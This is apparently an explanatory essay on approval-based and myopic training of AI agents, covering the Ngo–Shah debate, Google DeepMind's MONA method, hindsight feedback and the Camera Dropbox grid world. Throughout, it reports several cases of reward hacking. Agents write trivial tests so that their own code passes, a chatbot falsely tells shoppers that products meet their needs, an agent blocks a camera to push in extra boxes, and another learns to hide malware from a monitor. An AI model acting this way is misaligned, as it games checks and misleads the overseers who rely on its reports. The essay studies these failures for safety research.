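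From the approvals of 9 and 8.1, the robot at the gate can tell at once that it should walk to the door. Converted to rewards, both become 0, so the robot has to discover the delivery and learn over repeated trials that walking to the door made it possible. In Q-learning, the agent's targets also keep changing because they depend on its own estimates of later values, whereas a program that learns approval directly can fit a fixed set of labels. Ngo accepted that myopic training would do better if the conversion were the only change. But he thought ordinary training would have the advantage if overseers could also use later rewards to correct judgments that turned out to be wrong.

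Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward function can give an agent a reason to do something catastrophic, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. He pointed to an agent that played a boat-racing game by going in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each action would not have approved of the circling.

A person giving rewards might also have prevented the circling. Shah granted this but argued that people are better at giving approval than reward, and cited the COACH experiments. The TAMER experiments partly support him, since myopic agents learned well from the kind of praise that trapped planning agents. But those experiments used mazes and simple games in which the trainer already knew what the agent should do.

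Ngo replied that such tasks make approval look easier than it is. When an agent discovers strategies no person has thought of, he argued, people may be able to recognize a good outcome without knowing which actions lead to it. For example, the designers of AlphaGo only had to reward the Go-playing program for winning. Ngo estimated that its development would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

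### An email whose worth shows later

Ngo illustrated a drawback of myopic training with an agent that sends an email. In myopic training, the overseer must decide right away whether the email was good. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and then reward or punish the agent. The learning algorithm assigns the credit or blame to the email.

For example, suppose a short email gets a useful reply 70% of the time and a formal one 50% of the time, but the overseer expects the formal one to do better. A myopic agent keeps sending formal emails as long as the overseer believes this. An agent rewarded for useful replies can find out that the overseer is wrong.

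Shah answered that somebody has to predict the long-term effects, since no one can wait 100 years to give feedback on an action. For shorter tasks, he suggested letting the agent carry out the whole sequence before the overseer approves or disapproves of each step. Ngo called this "semi-myopia". The overseer could then read the reply before judging the email, and the agent would still not add up approvals across steps.

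But some of the danger returns when the overseer looks at the results. Suppose the agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer into thinking the eleventh state is wonderful. If the overseer then reviews the whole sequence, all ten actions get high approval, much as they would if the agent had planned to collect one large reward at the end. The manipulation is still rewarded, even though the overseer did the credit assignment. Shah agreed that an overseer who worries about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait for that many actions before judging them.

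Farquhar and colleagues, including Shah, later took the stricter view. They write that the overseer must base approval on how good an action seems for the future, without checking what actually happens. The overseer can still commission forecasts, ask the agent for explanations or spend thousands of hours on research. They accept that this requirement rules out some excellent plans that no human can understand.

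This drawback therefore depends mainly on how capable the overseer is. Shah hoped to make overseers more capable than the agents they train, using two methods that were then mostly theoretical. In *iterated amplification*, an overseer gets help from copies of earlier AI systems, each working on part of a question. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a judge, so the judge and one debater can together oversee the other. The trained agent could then be more capable than any human but still less capable than its overseer. Shah conceded that if the agent were more capable than its overseer, he would expect little or no advantage from myopic training.

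Byrnes doubts that these methods can produce powerful enough systems. Without them, he sees the overseer's knowledge as a severe constraint. An AI inventing new technology may consider plans in terms its overseer has never heard of, and neither the overseer nor a learned copy of the overseer can judge those plans.

### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically. In *myopic training*, the designers update the agent only on feedback for the current step. An agent that *thinks myopically* doesn't choose actions for their long-term consequences. Christiano describes Arthur as deciding in a particular way, and setting the discount factor to 0 during training doesn't guarantee that an agent will decide that way.

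An agent trained on foresighted approval could score highly in at least two ways. It might predict what the overseer will say and act on the prediction, or it might adopt the overseer's goal and pursue it directly. Both agents would get the same approval whenever the overseer correctly judged what serves the goal, so no one could use the feedback to tell them apart. They might act very differently once the overseer made a mistake or stopped watching.

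Christiano had worried about this in 2014, because Arthur might pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh's ratings. He suggested making the internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Not every step can be approval-directed, because working out what Hugh would approve of also takes steps, so at some level the program just follows its instructions.

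Even an agent that does think myopically can act as though it had wider concerns. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If there is a high enough chance that the game swaps the players' choices, each does better by cooperating, even though neither cares about anything beyond this one round. In the example, each player can then expect 1 point if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and −1 if neither does. An agent that doesn't know whether it is in training or in use faces a similar uncertainty, and might be deceptive as a result.

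A discount factor of 0 therefore removes one cause of planning over approval in an agent that learns from approval, but others may remain. Training gives the agent no reason to sacrifice approval now for more later, but the agent could still come to value approval for its own sake and plan to collect it in situations that training didn't cover. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related concern, which they credit largely to Ngo. An agent might reason about its own goals and take a single step that commits its future selves to them, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

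Shah didn't count myopic thinking among the main benefits of myopic training, so the point of agreement did little to weaken his case. It matters more to Evan Hubinger, another participant, who hoped that myopic thinking would prevent AI systems from deceiving their trainers. Hubinger favored training an agent to imitate its overseer's answers, because the overseer then never has to judge the consequences of the agent's actions.

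### Whether approval rewards power-seeking

Ngo's last argument was about what the overseer approves of. If an agent earns points for collecting berries, it has a reason to acquire land, money and influence, since these help with almost any goal. Suppose the overseer instead approves of actions according to how many berries they are likely to yield. An accurate overseer will approve of acquiring land because it leads to more berries.

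Suppose picking yields 1 berry per day, while seizing the neighbor's field takes a day and raises the yield to 3 berries per day from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, seizing the field has an action value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Picking today and seizing the field tomorrow is worth 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3. A myopic agent that receives these values as approval seizes the field at once, and so does an ordinary agent that plans over berries. Using the approval myopically prevents double counting but doesn't make the overseer's aim safer.

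Shah answered that a real overseer would see the agent trying to take over to get berries and disapprove. Ngo countered that an overseer who notices this could equally well punish it with a negative reward. But the two signals require different amounts of punishment, because stopping a planning agent means outweighing everything it stands to gain later, while stopping a myopic agent only means putting the action below the best alternative. Suppose the overseer rates each day's work by the berries picked and rates seizing the neighbor's field −5. A myopic agent compares −5 with 1 and picks berries. A planning agent gets 10 from picking in the old field forever and −5 + 27 = 22 from seizing the neighbor's, provided that the overseer goes back to rating the harvest afterwards. It seizes the field unless the rating for doing so is below −17.

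This advantage depends on the overseer recognizing the seizure. Turner argued that even an imperfect overseer provides some protection, because a dangerous plan requires the overseer to approve many actions, each judged separately. Ngo replied that these judgments are not independent if the overseer bases them all on the same forecast. An overseer who wrongly believes that a plan will end well may approve of every step in it.

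Ngo gave the example of an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will continue. If the agent plans to include propaganda and the overseer imagines the later chapters in enough detail, the propaganda may win over the overseer, who then rates the first paragraph higher. An overseer who can't foresee those details can't be influenced by them, but also can't reward plans that depend on details, such as the choice of nuts and bolts for a rocket months before its launch.

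Ngo concluded that an overseer good enough to train a competitive agent would have to predict the consequences that myopic training was supposed to exclude. By the end of the exchange, Shah thought the disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. He thought they often can, since much of what people do follows habits and rules of thumb, and many people don't calculate the outcome when they reject killing one person to save five.

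## MONA, which takes foresight only from the overseer

In 2025 Farquhar, Shah and five colleagues at Google DeepMind combined foresighted approval with myopic training and tried the combination on language models. They called it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the designer doesn't want. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a better rating for one reply is hacking in a single step. The hacking is multi-step when the undesired strategy needs at least two steps to pay off and no single step would be enough. A student who writes their own exam could do this by setting easy questions and then answering them.

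Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behavior. This works only if someone can recognize the behavior as bad, and a capable agent may find strategies that nobody understands. MONA withholds the later reward that would have taught the agent to set up such strategies, so it doesn't depend on anyone detecting them.

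### The objective and two proofs

At every step, MONA trains the agent to

choose the action a with the highest r(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This estimate takes the place of the later rewards that an ordinary agent adds up.

With perfect estimates, the agent loses nothing by this. Suppose rᴬ(s, a) is the expected value of γ·V\*(s′), where V\* is the state value under an optimal policy. The agent then maximizes

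r(s, a) + γ·V\*(s′) = Q\*(s, a)

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q\* is optimal, so the MONA agent is optimal too, although it never looks past the current step.

The total in this proof is level approval. The delivery robot stayed at the door because it added up its level approval scores. A MONA agent only compares the scores, so it avoids this problem. The word "improves" suggests difference approval instead, but a myopic agent makes the same choice under either kind of approval.

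Overseers rarely know the optimal values, so suppose instead that the estimate is γ·Vₑ(s′), where Vₑ is the return an expert would get from each state. The agent maximizes Qₑ(s, a), the value of taking action a and then letting the expert finish. The expert's value, Vₑ(s), is the average of Qₑ over the actions the expert might take, so the highest Qₑ is at least as large. Taking the highest-scoring action once and then handing over to the expert is therefore no worse than letting the expert do everything. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action does at least as well as the expert.

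Suppose the expert at the customer's door tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to deliver the parcel or wait. With γ = 0.9, the expert's value satisfies V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 9.1. A robot that imitates the expert perfectly also averages 9.1. A MONA robot compares 10 for delivering with 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.2 for waiting, so it delivers at once and earns 10.

However, the agent improves on the expert only one choice at a time. Suppose a shortcut to the door leads down an alley and through a back gate, but the expert would turn around if they found themselves in the alley. The expert's value for the alley then includes the walk back, so the robot never enters it. The same limit protects against multi-step reward hacking, because the agent gets no credit for starting a hack that the expert would never complete.

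### The incentives that remain

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about what a MONA agent has reason to influence. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows lead from each action, state and reward to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* on anything on a path of arrows from its action to a reward it is trying to maximize.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the current action affects the current state, which affects the next state and its reward, and so on to the end of the task. All of these rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control all present and future states and rewards. For a MONA agent, only the two rewards for the current step count, so it has an incentive to control those rewards and the current state, but nothing later.

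The theorem rules out the trade in which Arthur gave up a day's approval to make Hugh easier to please on every later day. But Arthur can still gain by influencing Hugh's approval of today's action. If he answers a letter badly and persuades Hugh that the reply is excellent before Hugh rates it, he benefits. Farquhar and colleagues allow designers to let an agent explain its action before a human overseer scores it, but note that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

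The size of a step therefore matters, because an agent could carry out an entire harmful plan within a step that covers a month of unsupervised work. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps safely below the size an agent would need to do unacceptable damage, and small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They don't know how small that is for a very capable agent.

The theorem also concerns the agent's incentives, not its behavior, so an action that looks good now might still happen to set up a hack that the agent exploits later. The researchers also could not prove that looking further ahead always brings more reward, and they constructed a decision problem in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 while an agent that considers two earns −91. They expect agents to stumble on hacks that take many steps far less often than they would find them through optimization,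 but this is a judgment about the real world, not part of the proof.

### Writing the exam and taking it

In the main experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the tests for its own code. It received a programming problem in plain English and first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then saw the problem and its tests, and wrote a program. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement in training by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

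A separate copy of the model, kept fixed during training, graded the tests. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The grader did not consider *coverage*, whether the tests together check everything the program should do. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for tests counted one tenth as much. To measure true quality, the researchers ran the programs on reliable tests that played no part in the reward.

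Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the tests credit for the program's reward, while MONA trained on each of the two steps as if it were a complete task. The grade for the tests served as the overseer's approval, since good tests are useful only for the program that follows. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds.

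Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on the reliable tests.

The two agents diverged gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both were writing better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returns its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs returned a fixed answer.

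In a simplified example, suppose a grader gives full marks, worth 0.1 per set, to both a set of ten varied tests and a set of ten copies of an easy test. If the agent's program would pass seven of the varied tests and all of the copies, that adds 0.7 for the varied set and 1.0 for the copies, bringing the totals to 0.8 and 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favors the copies. When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it counts only the grader's 0.1, so the agent has no incentive to prefer either set.

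This also means that MONA did not reward variety. The model's tests were somewhat narrow before training, and MONA did not reward making them narrower. If the model had started with trivial tests, this approval would not have trained it to write better ones. The researchers confirmed that agents tried multi-step hacks under both methods, so MONA did not avoid the hack just by failing to discover it. In a second two-step experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training again led to an undesired strategy that MONA avoided.

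The ordinary agent failed because its first action determined how its second would be judged, not because of double counting. Every episode had two steps, so the agent could not collect more approval by prolonging the task, and the grade for the tests was too small to matter much. Myopic training removes the incentive to influence that judgment as well as the incentive to accumulate level approval, so the experiment gives a separate reason for using approval myopically.

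MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. When writing its program, the agent could hard-code the expected output for each test input instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, but they call this a pragmatic argument.

In April 2025 the researchers added an inconclusive experiment to the paper. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to cooperate, even telling each other their limits, but they settled on bidding up to those limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the learning setup. Ordinary training evidently doesn't find every multi-step strategy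 that would earn more reward, and MONA can only prevent strategies that ordinary training would find.

### Six ways of building the approval

The proof of optimality shows that a MONA agent with perfect estimates maximizes the reward as the designer wrote it, even if that reward is flawed. In the test-writing task, a perfect forecast of measured reward would rate ten copies of an easy test highest, and a MONA agent trained on that forecast would learn the same hack as the ordinary agent. MONA's safety therefore depends on estimates that reflect what the overseer understands and wants.

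Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the estimate, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table shows how each does on the tests.

| Source of the approval | What the overseer would ask about the tests |
|---|---|
| Prediction, with the overseer finishing the task | Would they help the overseer write a good program? |
| Prediction, with the agent finishing the task | Would they help the agent write a good program? |
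| Prediction by a more powerful forecaster | What does a research team or prediction market expect? |
| Simulated outcome, with the overseer finishing the task | How many of them does the overseer's program pass? |
| Simulated outcome, with the agent finishing the task | How many does the agent's program pass in a simulation? |
| Observed outcome | How many does the agent's program actually pass? |

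An overseer who imagines finishing the task themselves will approve only steps they could follow up. This is very safe but restrictive, because people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have produced or carried out. If the overseer instead predicts how useful a step will be to the agent, they can approve steps they could not follow up themselves, though they still have to see why the step helps. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second approach to be the right choice in many cases, and say that their language-model experiments used it.

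A more powerful forecaster can help the overseer approve cleverer plans, but the overseer has to trust the forecaster. Traders in a prediction market might correctly predict that an agent will earn a high reward without mentioning that it will cheat to get it. The overseer would pass their forecast on as approval and unknowingly reward the cheating.

Simulated outcomes carry a further risk even if the overseer finishes the task, because the overseer might complete a hack without realizing it. In the test-writing task, an overseer who writes an honest sorting program will pass ten copies of an easy test but might fail one of ten varied tests. The easy tests would then get higher approval, and the agent would learn to write them.

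If the agent itself finishes the task in a perfect simulation, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the simulation is imperfect, hacks that depend on features of the world it leaves out at least earn no credit. If the overseer calculates the score from observed outcomes in the same way as ordinary training, MONA amounts to ordinary training. The discount factor is still 0, but the overseer's score already includes the future rewards.

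In one test on the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish the episode after the agent's first step, and they used the reward from this simulated outcome as the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it could still gain by influencing the frozen model. Multi-step reward hacking returned, although the training was as myopic as before.

### Foresight and hindsight

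If approval must not depend on outcomes, it depends on the overseer's forecast, which an agent can try to distort. Liang and colleagues found this problem serious enough to recommend instead that evaluators see the outcome before they give feedback.

In their main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who could not see the products' features. A shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask the chatbot which models had it. The researchers measured the shopper's actual benefit as −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the benefit was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

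When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose and actual benefit fell below 0. The chatbot had learned to falsely claim that products met requirements. They then trained a chatbot with *hindsight simulation*. A simulated shopper acted on the advice, a language model simulated the result of the purchase, and the evaluator rated the conversation only after seeing that result. The simulation can exclude the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated television by describing it falsely.

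A language model also played the evaluators during training, so the training results reflect simulated human foresight. To see how real people would respond, Liang and colleagues asked 200 participants to each shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
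|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. On average, those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with their actual benefit, so such ratings would have done little to correct a training method that relied on them.

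The MONA theorem doesn't rule out this incentive. The chatbot gets a high rating by misleading the evaluator about the present interaction, which a discount factor of 0 doesn't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight feedback may fix this single-step hack but can bring back multi-step hacks, as the frozen model did in the loan task. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as the assisted overseers Shah had hoped for.

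The two sets of results are compatible, because the outcomes differ in how easily an agent can exploit them. A chatbot cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution. In the test-writing task, the outcome is a score on tests that the agent wrote, so the overseer learns little from it about the program's quality. Hindsight is better when the overseer can judge the result more reliably than the forecast, and foresight is better when the agent's earlier actions could corrupt the result or the overseer's view of it. Many real tasks probably combine forecasts that are hard to judge with results that the agent could corrupt, and neither group tested the two kinds of feedback on such a task.

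### Costs and later tests

MONA agents will almost always collect less measured reward than ordinary agents because they don't maximize total reward. If the reward is accurate, this means they perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have scored it low, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, so giving up such moves would not have made the agent safer. When the reward may be wrong, a plan the overseer doesn't understand could be either a discovery or a reward hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

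For this reason they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They considered those systems too weak, and the settings they were used in too low in stakes, to justify MONA's drawbacks. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, but warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, because the agent may learn to hide the bad behavior. In their example, a scanner catches an agent sending malicious software to make money online. If ordinary training penalized the agent for being caught, it could learn to disguise the software, since this leads to more money later. With MONA, the disguise would bring no extra reward unless the overseer thought it was useful. They therefore saw a case for using MONA even in early 2025 if a developer could not tolerate a low rate of hidden failures and did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

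The original MONA experiments used approval that was easy to produce, such as a grade for each test. In harder tasks, designers would probably have to train a model to predict the overseer's approval, and that model would make mistakes. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the small grid world from the original paper. Two simple classifiers learned to predict the probability that an action would lead to the intended behavior and the probability that it would lead to reward hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

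In the original data, ordinary training produced reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with exact approval produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never hacked the reward, but it showed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect poor training rather than safe approval.

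The classifiers also needed examples labeled as reward hacking. A designer who has such examples already knows what the hack looks like, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has recognized. A more demanding test would train the approval model only on an overseer's forecasts and train the agent until it is competent.

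## The Camera Dropbox test of longer planning over approval

In Camera Dropbox, the small grid world that Heath also used, Farquhar and colleagues let agents with foresighted approval plan more than one step ahead. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, too few for approval to accumulate, but an episode of Camera Dropbox can last 50 steps.

The agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points toward the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. But the agent can block the camera's view by leaving one box in the bottom row, push the other box in without ending the episode, and then push in the first box too. The design comes from a 2015 example by the researcher Stuart Armstrong and represents cases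 in which an agent tampers with the sensors that its reward depends on.

The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per step. Farquhar and colleagues defined an ideal reward, which the agent never sees, that gives 1 point for the first box and −1 for each later one. If the intended behavior takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent's own reward is 0.92 for one box and 1.80 for two, while the ideal reward is 0.92 for one and −0.20 for two. A second box increases the agent's reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, so an agent that plans over the whole episode will push in both boxes whenever it can.

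The researchers calculated the best policy under the ideal reward and used its state value as the approval, so this is level approval. That policy pushes in exactly one box. The task has no discounting, so a position eight steps from success is worth 0.92 and a position one step from success is worth 0.99. The researchers added normally distributed random errors to imitate a fallible overseer.

They then varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up reward, from 1 to 50. They used value iteration, as in VI-TAMER, with one round of updates for each step of the horizon. A horizon of 1 gives MONA, and a horizon of 50 covers the whole episode. A horizon excludes all rewards beyond a set number of steps, whereas a discount factor reduces them gradually with distance. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward nine steps away counts for 39% and one eleven steps away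 for 31%. With a horizon of ten steps, the nearer reward counts in full and the farther one does not count.

### Longer horizons and noisier approval

With exact approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 didn't learn to hack the reward. As the horizon grew, hacking became more common across starting positions. When the approval contained errors, the agent often failed to push in any box unless it had a longer horizon. Even when the errors were large, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon at which the agent performed well without any reward hacking.

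The scoring explains why a myopic agent is so sensitive to errors here. A step toward success raises the value of the agent's position by 0.01 and a step away lowers it by 0.01, so the approvals for the two moves differ by only 0.02. In one comparison, the noisiest approval had errors with a standard deviation of 0.9. With independent errors of that size, the better move has the higher approval only about 51% of the time, and even a standard deviation of 0.1 raises this to only about 56%. An agent with a longer horizon can take into account the point awarded for the box itself, which is much larger than the difference between neighboring positions.

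Two variations tested how the safe range of horizons depends on the task. The first used larger grids, where both the intended behavior and the hack took more steps, and the overall pattern stayed the same. The second used four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started hacking. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers won't normally know how many steps a hack requires, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

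A limited horizon also doesn't fully prevent later rewards from influencing an agent's choices. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues warn of "strange interactions" when the horizon is longer than one step. For example, an agent with a horizon of five steps can take into account what it will do on its fourth step. On that step it will plan through the eighth, so rewards beyond the original five steps can indirectly affect its first choice. The researchers expect this to be less dangerous than planning for those rewards directly, but they say the effect is hard to predict.

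### Approval once or at every step

The paper describes planning over several steps in two ways that can lead to very different behavior. Both are still in the version of April 2025. In the main text, the agent adds up the task's own rewards over M steps and then adds approval once, for what lies beyond them. In simplified form, without discounting, it maximizes

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M + V(s_M)

where V(s_M) is the approval for the state it reaches after M steps. In the appendix on implementation, the researchers instead add approval to the reward and then run value iteration for M steps. Read literally, this means that the agent maximizes

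[r₁ + V(s₁)] + [r₂ + V(s₂)] + … + [r_M + V(s_M)]

where s₁ is the state after the first step, s₂ the state after the second, and so on. With a horizon of 1 the two formulas are the same. At any longer horizon, the appendix version adds up level approval.

Suppose a box is just above the hole and the agent is just above the box. Pushing now earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and ends the episode. The agent could instead step away to a position worth 0.98 and then step back to the position worth 0.99. The table compares three plans for an agent with a three-step horizon. The last column adds difference approval, the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, at every step.

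| Plan | Approval once | Level approval at every step | Difference approval at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push now | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Step away, return, push | 0.97 | 2.94 | −0.02 |
| Step away, return, step away | 0.95 | 2.92 | −0.04 |

With approval added once, the agent pushes now, because it loses only 0.01 for each step it delays. With level approval added at every step, it steps away, because waiting lets it count the same future box three times. If it replans from each new position with the same horizon, it will keep putting off the push. This is the same problem the delivery robot had, and here it begins at a horizon of 2, where stepping away and returning totals 1.95.

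With difference approval, the appendix method ranks the plans the same way as the formula in the main text. The values of the states in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and each total in the last column is exactly 0.99 lower than the corresponding total with approval added once. But the appendix describes approval as the value function of the intended policy with noise added, which is a level rather than a difference.

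Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy. They say that M rounds of value iteration are equivalent to the formula in the main text, which is true if approval enters only once. They also thank the researcher Neel Nanda for pointing out a subtle problem in their earlier descriptions of planning over M steps, but they don't say what the problem was.

### How much of the failure is double counting

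If the experiment followed the appendix literally, its results at longer horizons may mix double counting with ordinary reward hacking. This is an inference from the formulas, not a finding of the paper. The mixture would affect how to read the results, because ordinary reward hacking comes from planning over a reward that wrongly gives credit for the second box, while double counting could make the agent behave badly even if that reward were correct.

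The run without approval shows that hacking doesn't require double counting. Farquhar and colleagues set the approval to 0 everywhere, which makes the two formulas identical. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, because a short one included no reward for approaching a box. At the full horizon, this agent is an ordinary planner, and its best plan is to block the camera and collect both points.

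Double counting with exact approval should mainly cause delay. Before the first box is in the hole, the agent can collect almost 1 point of approval per step by staying close to success. Once the box is in, the intended policy has nothing left to gain, so approval falls to about 0 or slightly below. Pushing in a second box earns 1 point but takes several more steps, each of which would have earned nearly as much if the agent had kept waiting. An agent that added up exact level approval at every step would therefore rather wait than hack.

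The agents with long horizons hacked even with exact approval. The safe horizon also grew when blocking the camera took more boxes, as expected if hacking starts once the agent's horizon is long enough to complete the hack. Double counting would start at a horizon of 2 however many boxes were needed. These results suggest that the hacking with exact approval came mostly from planning over the flawed reward. They also suggest that, despite the description in the appendix, the experiment may have added approval only once, or in a form closer to a difference.

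The results with noisy approval are harder to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues report that the agent avoided hacking better with no approval than with very noisy approval, so the noisy approval must have contributed to the hacking. Suppose an error makes the approval for one position 0.9 too high. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, about one position in six will be overrated by at least that much. An agent that adds approval at every step can return to that position ten times and collect 9 extra points, far more than any box is worth. This gives it a reason to keep the episode going, and blocking the camera lets it push in a box without ending the episode. But approval added only once could also lead the agent to a bad position, since it would still plan to end up where the error is largest, so the comparison is consistent with double counting but doesn't establish it.

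Researchers could separate the two effects by running both formulas on the same grid and recording how long the agent waits before it pushes in the first box. Counting boxes wouldn't be enough, because an agent that delayed for 49 steps and then pushed in one box would count as a success even though double counting had wasted most of the episode.

### When looking further ahead earns less

Farquhar and colleagues show that planning further ahead can lower performance, though they think it is roughly right that shorter horizons favor safety and longer ones favor performance. In their decision problem, the agent's only real choice is between an upper and a lower path, each with rewards over three steps. An agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

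The following rewards, for example, would produce those totals.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

After one step, the upper path is ahead by 1 to −1. After two steps, the lower path is ahead by 9 to −9, and after three, the upper path is far ahead. The one-step agent chooses the upper path, which is correct only by luck, and the two-step agent wrongly chooses the lower path. Only an agent that plans perfectly over the full horizon is sure to collect the most reward.

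This failure involves no approval and no double counting, so a drop in performance at a longer horizon isn't by itself a sign of either. Adding an overseer's approval once, for the state at the edge of the horizon, would prevent it. If that approval accurately forecast the last reward, the two-step agent would compare −9 + 100 with 9 − 100 and take the upper path.

### Heath's reproduction and learned approval

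The value-iteration agents could calculate the consequences of every move. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the same grid with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. Over ten runs of each method, MONA with exact approval learned to push in one box, while ordinary training learned to block the camera. When they started MONA from a policy that always hacked, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as MONA needed to learn the intended behavior from scratch.

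In March 2026, Heath independently checked these results against the data that the DeepMind team had released, but did not repeat the full training runs. He also repackaged the code to make it easier for others to run, and reran the value-iteration version. The table shows the released results beside those of his best agent with learned approval.

| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
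|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Failure | 0.7% | 0.1% | not reported |

Heath built five interchangeable kinds of approval for the same training program: exact, noisy, deliberately misspecified, learned, and learned with calibration. *Calibration* adjusts a classifier's outputs so that, for example, predictions of 70% come true about 70% of the time. He tried horizons of 1 and 4 steps, 512 or 2,048 training examples for the classifiers, and between 768 and 3,072 steps of agent training. The best agent had a horizon of 1 step and a calibrated classifier trained on 512 examples.

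None of the agents with learned approval returned to frequent reward hacking, and most failed at the task. The best agent trained for the equivalent of about 31 full-length episodes, compared with about 20,000 in the original experiment.

His setup is still closer than the original to a direct test of double counting, because his formula for longer horizons adds up only the approval at each step. Each score comes from the classifiers' predictions, so it is already a forecast of how the episode will end. Suppose the score is 0.7 while the agent waits near the hole and 1 when it pushes in the box. With a horizon of 1, the agent compares 1 with 0.7 and pushes. With a horizon of 4, waiting three times and then pushing totals 3.1, while pushing at once totals 1.

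An agent that had learned to maximize this sum would put off the push, and its low success rate would look much like the failures Heath saw. His agents had too little training for us to tell from their failures whether this happened. Training agents for longer at horizons of 1 and 4, with the same learned approval, could help us find out. If the classifiers are accurate and double counting is the problem, the agent with a horizon of 1 should finish the task, while the agent with a horizon of 4 should keep waiting.

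## Step scores added up in language-model training

Heath's classifiers learned approval from few examples. Developers of language models that solve math problems have trained scorers on far more data, and some have added up the step scores during training. A language model can write a solution of any length, so it has many opportunities to increase its total score by adding steps.

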